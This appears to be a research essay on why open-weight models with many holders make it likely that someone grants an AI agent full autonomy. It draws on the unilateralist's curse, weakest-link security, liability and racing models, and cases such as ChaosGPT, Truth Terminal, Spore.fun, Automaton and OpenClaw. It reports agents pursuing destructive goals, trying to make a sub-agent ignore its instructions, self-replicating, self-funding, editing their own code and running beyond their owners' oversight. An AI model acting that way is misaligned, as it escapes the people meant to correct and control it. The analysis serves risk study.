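As the group grows, each scientist's chance of acting on a favourable impression shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery therefore levels off, at about 42% in this example, instead of rising towards 100%. In the formula for grants, p falls as fast as N rises, so Np stays about the same. This limit depends on how accurate the impressions are and how bad each mistake is. If wrongly publishing is twice as bad as wrongly staying silent, the limit is 18%, but a large group also suppresses 54% of good discoveries.

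This equilibrium is fragile. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that the best strategy identical people can share is always an equilibrium, but that if it involves chance, any one person can change their own chances without affecting the expected outcome. A scientist who publishes on every favourable impression loses nothing as long as the other 14 keep to 15%, but if all 15 do the same, the full curse returns.

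Real people show some restraint, though usually too little. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study in which firms bidding in federal auctions dealt with the winner's curse impressively well. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments on unilateral decisions, including scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and economic games for members of the public. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also sometimes declined to do things that seemed desirable, to avoid sole responsibility for a bad result, but this tendency was usually weaker. Fear of responsibility reduced excessive unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

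In one of the games, a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member has a private hint of known reliability about which box contains the prize. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation based on the results, estimates how reliable a hint has to be before people insist on box B. With a one-cent prize and a group of three, they require about 76%, and the optimum is 75%. In a group of 50, they require 77%, but the optimum is 97%. If this is right, people barely adjust to the size of the group. A popular open-weight model has far more than 50 holders, and none of them knows how many there are.

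### When acting alone does good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often benefited the world. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing in hospitals, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay argues that social pressure and punishment already discourage dissent, so telling people to conform would mostly slow progress. It adds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor.

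Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have done better if everyone had followed their advice, because dissidents and visionaries started much of what people now recognise as progress. Presumably few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would have voted for him to leak the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But Bostrom and colleagues say people may remember the successes of unilateral action more readily than its failures. They also think the curse may once have been useful because it offset excessive deference to authority, and that this deference has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment. If so, the curse could have done more good than harm in the past and still be dangerous now.

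Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher whose computer search finds a possible malaria drug should pass it on even if the search also flags side effects, because the later stages of development are meant to catch such dangers. Markets similarly encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think worthless. Society often has ways to absorb individual errors or even benefit from them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where those protections are missing, as they tend to be for rare but extreme dangers, under-regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong uses future AI as the example that fits all three.

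Armstrong's answer seems more useful. A good record for unilateral action in general is weak evidence about acts that do extreme and irreversible harm, because few people have been able to do such harm. But Armstrong's answer also means that how much the curse matters depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake afterwards. The weakest-actor argument depends on this too, because it assumes that nobody can stop a runaway agent.

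### How the two arguments differ

Both arguments need only one person to act, and in both a larger group makes a bad outcome more likely, but they have less in common than these similarities suggest.

| | Unilateralist's curse | Weakest-actor argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Everyone wants the common good | Mixed, including profit and malice |
| Reason for a harmful act | Error about its value | Error, indifference or intent |
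| The act | The same value whoever does it | Grants with different models, tools and money |
| After the first act | Further acts make no difference | Every grant adds risk |

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* defines the curse for people who undertake an act if and only if they judge it positive by goals they all share. Some holders might fit this definition, such as the people Hendrycks and colleagues worry about, who set a chatbot free because they think it deserves freedom. The lens trader doesn't fit, because the trader never asked whether an unsupervised trading agent would be good for the world, and a better estimate of V* would not have changed the trader's decision. Selfish and malicious holders can also make grants, so p is larger than it would be if grants came only from honest error.

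*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* observes that most research on controlling AI assumes an organisation with at least some interest in staying in control. Holders who make the kind of mistake the curse describes may well have that interest but misjudge the danger. Someone who gives up control on purpose has no such interest, so better warnings would not help.

Grants of autonomy also differ from the single act in the model because their effects add up. Once somebody has published a discovery, a second publication changes little, so each of the 15 scientists could ignore every case in which a colleague published. A holder's decision to grant autonomy matters even if others have already granted it. The holder therefore has no reason to consider only the case in which everyone else declined, and the reasoning that restrained the scientists does not apply.

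The curse fits better if the danger depends mostly on the model and little on the details of each grant of autonomy. Leaving a particular model unsupervised may then be safe for everyone or for no one, and the most optimistic holder is likely to try it first.

As with the curse, good intentions still do not protect a large group. Suppose ten million holders all want the best for everyone and would give a model full autonomy only if they thought this would do good. Even if the true value were five standard deviations below zero, so that only one person in 3.5 million would misjudge it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one holder did. A bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre, but real judgments probably contain more large errors than a bell curve does, which would make the chance higher.

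The curse applies much better to a developer's decision to release a model than to a holder's decision about how to use it. A release is a single act, and several developers may be able to release much the same model. In August 2025, OpenAI tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If one developer withholds such a model, the most optimistic developer can still decide for everyone by releasing its own, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn.

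Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case from the 1970s. Four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

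### Can anonymous downloaders conform?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity. When any one person in a group could act alone, those who act for the common good should each become less likely to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. Most ways of following this principle require people to recognise the kind of situation they are in, and all require good intentions. The lens trader would probably regard the agent as a private business matter and never think of the principle.

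The simplest way to avoid the curse is to talk. The scientists could pool their evidence and might come to agree. But *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, noted that the participants "may not even know of each other's existence", and this is normal for people who download a model. Some of them meet in online forums, but the most reckless one may not be there. Even people who know each other may share all their information and still disagree.

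Holders can exercise rational restraint without talking to each other, but it works only if they have a decent estimate of N and almost all of them comply. If the 15 scientists were a million holders deciding on a single act, with equally accurate impressions, each holder with a favourable impression should act with a probability of only about two in a million. If the act was harmful and just ten holders always followed their own impressions, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them went ahead, even if everyone else did nothing.

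People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else. To show that even an arbitrary rule would work, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the tallest person capable of the act should decide and everyone else should abstain. A single decider makes fewer mistakes overall than the 15 rational scientists. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt the rule, and it wouldn't work for strangers on the internet because they can't tell who is tallest.

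Deferring to existing laws and customs is more practical, because people can do it without knowing one another or estimating N. But national laws differ, and if everyone obeys their own country's law, the most permissive country decides for the rest. Custom may even make the problem worse. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes openly sharing software as routine and expected in AI research, so a researcher who deferred to that custom would publish.

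Many holders also ignore the limits that developers build into their models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Removing safeguards is different from granting full autonomy, and some may do it for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction. But there is little reason to expect people who remove safeguards to supervise their agents because a developer asks them to.

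A majority vote works best in theory, but nobody has a list of the people who hold a particular open-weight model. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those capable of an act may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. People who distrust autonomous agents are presumably less likely to download a model and set one up. A vote among everyone who might be affected by a grant of autonomy would avoid this problem, but a catastrophic risk affects the whole world. Neither kind of vote would stop holders who intend to go ahead whatever the result.

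An imagined vote is the most suitable method for holders who do not know each other. Before acting, a holder asks whether most of the people who could do the same thing would approve, and goes ahead only if they probably would. A well-meaning enthusiast might realise that most people would object to an unsupervised agent with a bank account, and switch the approvals back on. This could prevent some grants of autonomy, but people can overestimate how many others share their views, and the method fails completely with a holder who does not care what others think.

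Smaller groups whose members can find each other have been better at agreeing to hold back. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for risks after two studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons. Leading AI developers are few enough to make such an agreement. They are also closer to the conditions in which Lewis and colleagues found people more reluctant to act alone, although they have a great deal of money at stake.

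## How much do holders' incentives matter?

The value of p depends on what a holder gains by leaving an agent unsupervised, and on how much of the possible harm would fall on that holder. Suppose the lens trader spends three hours a week checking the agent's purchases and values that time at $50 an hour. Switching off the approvals would save $150 of time a week. If the unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each week of losing the $5,000 in its account, the expected loss is $100, so the trader gains $50 a week on average.

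Now suppose the agent also has a one in a billion chance each week of causing a catastrophe that costs other people $1 trillion. That adds $1,000 a week to the expected harm, but the trader bears none of it. Even if the catastrophe would also kill the trader, who values their life at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth only one cent a week to them. Owners' self-interest therefore gives fair protection against agents that waste their money but almost none against a catastrophe.

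Holders fall roughly into four classes by motive, though one person can belong to several.

| Holder | What autonomy offers | What restrains the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Bears the losses if the agent misbehaves | Saved time and attention | Fear of losing money, data or customers |
| Gains while others bear the harm | Profit, speed, market share | Law, reputation, conscience |
| Acts from curiosity or conviction | Entertainment, publicity, service to a cause | Running costs, boredom, disapproval |
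| Wants harm | Attacks that continue without the attacker | Lack of skill or money, doubt that the agent would obey |

### Convenience and profit

People find supervision tedious even when they would bear the losses themselves. The best figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on Anthropic's closed models. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. Those sessions don't give the agent full autonomy, since the user may be watching and Anthropic can cut the agent off. Most of the requests are presumably harmless too, but the figures fit the drift towards unthinking approval that Feng and colleagues describe.

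*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this problem by asking people to supervise an agent through a simulated day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: people had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own habits. The practitioners reported scrutinising an agent less when they trust it or are short of time, and more when the task is important or an action could destroy something. This is sensible when the risks are visible, but people can't tell from a permission request that an action might contribute to a catastrophe.

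In a survey of 289 people in the United States, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that those who expected to save money were keener to automate a task. In their written answers, though, respondents preferred to have the AI do much of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. If the figures from Claude Code are a guide, some of them would give up that control in practice because they were tired of exercising it.

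Holders have a stronger reason to give a model full autonomy when they profit and others bear the harm. A firm might run an agent that floods a market with fake reviews or takes risks with customers' data, and the better the agent does its job, the more the firm earns. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half the population. If people became altruistic enough to hold out for 2%, that would help only if the actual saving fell between the old threshold and the new one. Giving an agent full autonomy is rarely worth 1% of a person's income today, but an agent that reliably earned money unsupervised would easily be worth more than that.

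People who give a model autonomy out of curiosity do not expect income from it, so a poor return would not deter them. Whoever launched ChaosGPT, for example, had nothing obvious to gain. Such people stop paying for hardware when the novelty wears off, and the agent then stops running unless it can earn its own costs. People who act from conviction are probably more persistent. Someone who believes that an AI deserves freedom may accept a loss to provide it, and would see supervision as part of the injustice they are trying to end.

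### People who want harm

Bostrom calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if doing so would badly harm them, the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions, or a wish to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment could deter them. At that rate, ten million holders would include more than ten such people. Righetti's estimates for biological attacks are lower, but Righetti counts attempts in a single year, while Bostrom counts people.

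People in the apocalyptic residual might not want to grant full autonomy. An attacker with a particular target has good reason to watch the agent, since it might fail, attract attention or attack the wrong thing. Full autonomy suits someone who wants destruction of any kind, or who expects to be arrested and wants the attack to continue. Some of the residual would therefore misuse an open-weight model without giving it full autonomy.

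Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from technologies that let individuals do so by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere across several orders of magnitude, with each tenfold band equally likely. Halving the group then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half the group's current size and its full size. That factor of two covers 30% of one tenfold band, which is 10% of a range of three bands and 5% of a range of six. The astronomer Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, is more hopeful and proposes deradicalisation as a way to shrink the group. Bostrom's estimate is for technologies so destructive that a few people may be enough. But if the expected number of catastrophic grants of autonomy is well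 below one, halving the number of willing people halves the risk.

People who want to cause harm also need the means to do it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* grades possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. For technical sophistication, people in the lowest tier can only write prompts, those in the second can run their own copy of a model, and those in the third can build workflows in which the model acts autonomously over many steps. The financial tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

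The taxonomy gives two examples. One is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and plans for one to six months. The other is a gang of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million who build software around AI models but want results within a week. A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both, though they need quite different help from a model. The gang looks better equipped to give an agent autonomy in a way that matters, since it has the money and can build the software. But it wants to be paid, which gives it a reason to keep control of the agent, and the microbiologist may have no such reason.

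The taxonomy grades capacity but not motive, so it helps more with estimating the effective number of holders than with estimating p. Its evidence suggests that few violent extremists have had much money. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's dollars. The exception that worries people is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its sarin programme cost roughly $69 million.

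### When holders depend on each other's care

Economists have studied what happens when people share protection but each decides how much to contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared ordinary shared goods, which depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, with weakest-link goods, such as the sea wall, and best-shot goods, whose supply equals the largest contribution. A city with several walls has a best-shot defence if only the highest wall matters. Defence against runaway agents may work the same way if one strong defender is enough.

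Varian turned these ideas into a model of computer systems. Each person i chooses an amount of effort x<sub>i</sub>, which costs c<sub>i</sub> per unit, and receives a value v<sub>i</sub> if the system works. With two people, the expected payoff to each is

P(F(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>)) × v<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>i</sub>

F is the sum, minimum or maximum of people's efforts, and P is the chance that the system works given that combined effort. Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the last, so each person has a level beyond which more effort is not worth the cost, even if all of it would count toward F. That level is higher for people with a higher ratio of benefit to cost (v/c).

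In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful person. Each person matches the others up to their own limit, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the most care anyone will take. They may all take less, because if one person does nothing, the others have no reason to do anything. Varian finds that people reach the maximum when they act in turn and can see what the others have done, but anonymous holders of an open-weight model cannot see one another's precautions.

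For example, suppose two firms connect their agents to a shared payment system, and an intruder would get in through whichever agent has less supervision. If that agent's owner supervises it for x hours a week, the system has an x/(1 + x) chance of staying safe that week. An hour of supervision costs either firm $100. A safe week is worth $10,000 to the large firm and $400 to the small one, so their benefit-to-cost ratios are 100 and 4. If the system's safety depended only on its own supervision, the large firm would choose nine hours, making the system 90% reliable. The small firm would choose one hour, making the system 50% reliable, because a second hour would add only $67 in expected benefit for another $100.

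Since the lower figure determines the outcome, both firms supervise for one hour and the system is 50% reliable. The best combined result comes when each supervises for about 6.2 hours, which makes the system 86% reliable. This would leave the small firm about $380 worse off and the large one about $3,090 better off, so the large firm could pay the small one to supervise for longer. It can do this only if it knows the small firm exists and can check what that firm does.

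Adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable only if their incentives differ. If ten more firms like the small one join, reliability stays the same, because each supervises for one hour. If one firm joins that values a safe week at $225, it will supervise for only half an hour, and reliability will fall to 33%. A firm that values a safe week at $100 or less won't supervise at all, which makes failure certain.

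### Making careless holders pay

Liability can change these incentives, but Varian shows that the type of liability matters. When protection depends on total effort, a fine can produce the right amount of care if it equals the losses a failure causes everyone else and falls on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost.

Strict liability, which makes one party compensate the others for every failure, does not work in the weakest-link case. If the small firm had to cover all the large firm's losses, the large firm would have no reason to supervise its own agent, and the intruder would get in through the large firm. A negligence rule avoids this because only a firm that falls short of a court's standard of care pays for the other's losses. With a standard of 6.2 hours, the small firm would rather comply than risk owing $10,000, so the system reaches its best level.

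This works only if the small firm can pay. If it has just $1,000 to lose, it does better to risk bankruptcy and supervise for 2.7 hours, which makes the system 73% reliable. Hardly any holder could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of having to pay adds little. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives businesses a reason to be careful by making those who deploy modified models liable for them, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that this kind of liability does not deal with non-commercial misuse.

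Varian's model fits AI agents best when they share something that one careless holder can expose, such as a payment system or a set of passwords. It also explains why holders with little at stake take little care, and why the caution of large companies doesn't make them more careful. It fits separate agents less well, because their risks add up and each careful holder still lowers the total. In Varian's weakest-link case, ten identical firms are as safe as one, but if each ran a separate system with a 90% chance of getting through the week safely, all ten would do so only 35% of the time.

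The model also assumes that everyone wants the system to work. A holder who wants to cause harm places a negative value on success and would take no precautions, even ones without drawbacks. Curiosity is easier to include, because lost fun can count as a drawback of supervision.

### Racing to deploy

Competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

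A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team weighs a better chance of winning against the danger of winning with an unsafe AI. With n teams, these balance when safety equals μ/(n × enmity), capped at 1, so more teams and more enmity mean less safety. The table applies the model's formulas for three states of knowledge. It sets μ to 1, which means that a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

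| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Disaster is least likely when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

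Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

People in a laboratory race responded to their rivals more than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant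 difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are less secure than results predicted in advance.

The users of one released model are in a different kind of race, because they already have the same weights and none of them can win by building the model first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that this sort of equality can slow a race. In Gan's model, competing developers rush because each wants to arrive first and counts only its own share of the danger. If they all published their findings at once, nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added, so they would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together.

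Only half of that applies to users. Users of a shared model don't have to race to build it, but they can still compete for customers, and each of a million users bears a tiny share of the harm from any catastrophe. Sharing a model may also make them compete harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small μ means rivals are close in capability and can gain a lot by cutting precautions, and when μ is near zero they take none. Two lens traders with the same model and similar scaffolds may find that the easiest way to get ahead is to stop checking what the agent buys.

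There is also no single winner whose level of safety decides the outcome. Every trader who drops supervision adds some risk, including those who go out of business. But most holders don't compete with one another. A hobbyist has no rivals, for example, so a million downloads don't mean a million competing teams.

### More holders or more careful ones

Bostrom points out that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would worry us little if only one in a million such actors would choose to launch one. The danger comes from incentives that tempt ordinary people. The formula for grants leads to the same conclusion. If five holders each have a one in a million chance of making a grant, the chance that at least one does is 0.0005%, but if competition raises each holder's chance to 50%, the chance that at least one does rises to 97%.

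In that formula, a tenfold rise in N and a tenfold fall in p cancel exactly. With a million holders and a p of one in a million, the yearly chance of a grant is 63%. A tenfold fall in p lowers that chance to 9.5%, and a tenfold rise in N brings it back to 63%.

In practice, a fall in the average p rarely cancels out growth in the number of holders, because new holders do not make the old ones more careful. If nine million people join the first million, the average p falls tenfold only if none of the newcomers would ever grant a model full autonomy. If newcomers are a tenth as likely to do so as the original holders, the expected number of grants rises from 1 to 1.9, and the chance of at least one rises from 63% to 85%.

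Removing the most common motive for granting full autonomy could cut p tenfold among existing holders. If 90% of grants came from people who were tired of approving the AI's actions, less tedious supervision might prevent nearly all of those. But the remaining grants could be the most dangerous. Suppose the other 10% came from people who wanted to cause harm, and each of those was 100 times as likely to end in catastrophe. Preventing all the grants by tired people would then cut the number of grants tenfold but the expected number of catastrophes by only about 8%.

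New holders' behavior may also change over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. If new holders of open-weight models do the same, their p will start low and rise over the following months.

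Most of the people who would give an agent full autonomy for fun or on principle are probably among the first to download a model. Later holders are more likely to do it because it is convenient or because a competitor already has. They will also have better scaffolds, more examples to copy and perhaps software that runs unsupervised by default.

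## What have holders actually done?

People began giving AI agents open-ended goals as soon as popular scaffolds existed. A few have since given agents money and tried to make it impossible for anyone, themselves included, to interfere with them. The public cases leave little doubt that some people will grant autonomy when they can. They are weaker evidence that people will grant it to open-weight models, because several of the agents ran on closed models, and weaker still that people will grant it to agents that could do serious damage.

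### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user launched ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it ran in "continuous" mode, meaning it would run until it finished. It could search the web, save files, post on Twitter and start other agents, but it apparently had no money.

ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb, and tweeted about it to attract like-minded followers. It also started a second agent to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused on peace, and ChaosGPT tried and failed to get it to ignore its instructions. When VICE reported on the experiment, the only results were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

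Dickson uses ChaosGPT to predict what people will do with open models, but only its scaffold was open. It ran on GPT models whose weights OpenAI had not published, so every step went through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have closed the account. The user posted a video of the run, so somebody was presumably watching. So although ChaosGPT had a terrible goal, it fell well short of full autonomy.

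### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal did run on an open-weight model, and it became rich. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand. Lazar (2024) describes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* how Ayrey fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B on his conversations with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus. The resulting bot had a crude sense of humour and a religion based on an obscene internet joke. It began posting on X in June 2024.

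The next month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin after an exchange of posts. A timeline of the affair, *Truth Terminal*, says the money went to Ayrey's own wallet. In October, somebody created a cryptocurrency called GOAT in honour of the bot's religion, and an anonymous account sent the bot a link to it. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, and approved a post saying it did. Speculators then sent the bot large gifts of cryptocurrency, hoping for more publicity. GOAT's total value passed $1 billion, and *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the bot's own holdings peaked at over $50 million in 2025.

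Ayrey never gave the bot full autonomy. Walker explains that it cannot post without Ayrey, who tries to choose the response that best represents its intent but steers it away from anything truly horrible. Ayrey says that letting it run completely on its own would be easy but "irresponsible". People tried to trick the bot into sending them money, but Lazar calls these attempts pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey also controlled the wallet, though he has since set up an organisation to hold the bot's assets until the law lets AIs own property.

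Later accounts tend to omit these details. A person created the GOAT coin, but Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the bot issued it and ran its own account autonomously. The bot's admirers also had a financial stake in its independence. In October 2024, a spelling mistake in one of its posts made traders suspect that a human was writing them, and GOAT fell by nearly 60%, according to The Defiant's *Human-Like Typo by AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. When buyers will pay for autonomy, an agent's maker has equally good reasons to grant it and to exaggerate it.

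### Spore.fun

Developers can convince doubters that an agent is autonomous by locking themselves out of its accounts. Nous Research, an AI developer, put an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agent had sole control of an email account, a Twitter account and a wallet, and its developers never had the passwords. Anyone could confirm this by checking the published code against a fingerprint from the chip.

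Spore.fun used the same kind of hardware to let agents reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out secure computing power, launched it in December 2024. Each agent had a wallet and an X account, and started by issuing its own cryptocurrency, which was supposed to pay for its computing. If the currency's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring by copying its settings with random changes and opening a wallet for each child. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself. People could trade the currencies, talk to the agents online and vote on proposals, but under the rules only an AI could create another AI.

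Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months, collected 17,214 posts by the original agent and interviewed two of the developers. The breeding worked as designed, and the original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The agents had more trouble with the outside world than their designers had expected. Traders called snipers watched the agents' wallets and bought up each new currency the moment it appeared, which left none for ordinary buyers and deprived the new agent of funds. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Trolls found that an insult repeated often enough would fill an agent's memory, and the agent would start repeating it. The agents also depended on X, which limits every account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend bots it considers manipulative.

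Spore.fun came much closer to full autonomy than Truth Terminal, because its agents had money and nobody had to approve their actions. Although its developers had set out to remove human control, they kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent, and they watched the system closely enough to repair it when it failed.

Agents like these could also end up unsupervised without anyone deciding that they should. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that an agent with its own wallet keeps running after its owner dies, loses the password or loses interest, for as long as it can pay its bills. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard from 2035. Its real-world example is Spore.fun, whose agents had attentive developers. Still, an estimate of p that counts only deliberate grants of autonomy would leave out owners who supervise an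 agent for a year and then forget about it.

### Automaton

In February 2026, a developer who goes by Sigil Wen announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as CryptoRank reported. The project's page, Conway Research's *Automaton*, shows how little effort it now takes to give an AI autonomy. The user types a few commands and supplies a name, a starting instruction and a creator's address. The software then creates a wallet for the agent and starts a loop in which the agent can run programs, rent servers, register web addresses and spend money without approval.

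The agent can edit its own code while it runs. If it does well, it can rent a server for a child agent, put money in the child's wallet and write the child's first instructions. When the parent agent's balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, and when the balance reaches zero, it stops.

Some limits remain. A short "constitution", which the agent cannot edit, forbids it to harm people, even to survive, but this works only if the model obeys. A log records every change the agent makes to itself, and its creator has the right to inspect the log but may not do so. Because the software is open source, a user could also remove both limits.

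In an interview two days after the announcement, Wen said that thousands of the agents were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his credit cards. If this account is accurate, Wen was paying for many agents that were meant to support themselves. He was vague about which of them made money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence that any agent can cover its own costs for long.

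The figure of thousands is Wen's own, and one enthusiast can start many agents. But if it is even roughly right, many people can grant AI autonomy at about the same time. One person published a scaffold, and within days many others had used it to do much the same thing.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told Wen that the idea was wrong. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He thinks this currently produces slop that solves nobody's problems, but with more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of the economy.

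Wen argues that building such agents in the open, where a community can watch how they develop, is safer than building them behind closed doors. Open code lets people study the scaffold, but it doesn't show them what any particular agent is doing with its money. Open code is also why thousands of agents could start within days.

### OpenClaw

The most popular agent software offers convenience rather than independence. OpenClaw is a scaffold that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can install new skills from a marketplace or rewrite its own code, and users connect it to their files, email, calendars and other accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that some users let it control their homes or trade shares. Qu and colleagues mention people trying it for freelance work. The lens trader could have used OpenClaw to build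 the trading agent.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, by May 2026. That made it the sixth most-starred project on the site five months after its first code appeared. Automaton had about 4,500 stars three months after its launch, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. A star is only a bookmark, but if stars reflect demand, far more people want an assistant than an independent digital being, so most grants of autonomy will probably come from people who stop checking on their assistants.

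Many OpenClaw users have also left their agents open to strangers. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 copies that anyone could reach over the internet, although the designers meant the software to stay on a personal device. Over 15,000 of them had known flaws that would let an attacker run programs on the machine. Some users had exposed their agents on purpose, and others had set them up incorrectly. An owner who would never grant a model full autonomy might still lose control of an agent this way.

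These figures don't show how many people let OpenClaw handle money unsupervised. Presumably some do, but nobody seems to have counted them.

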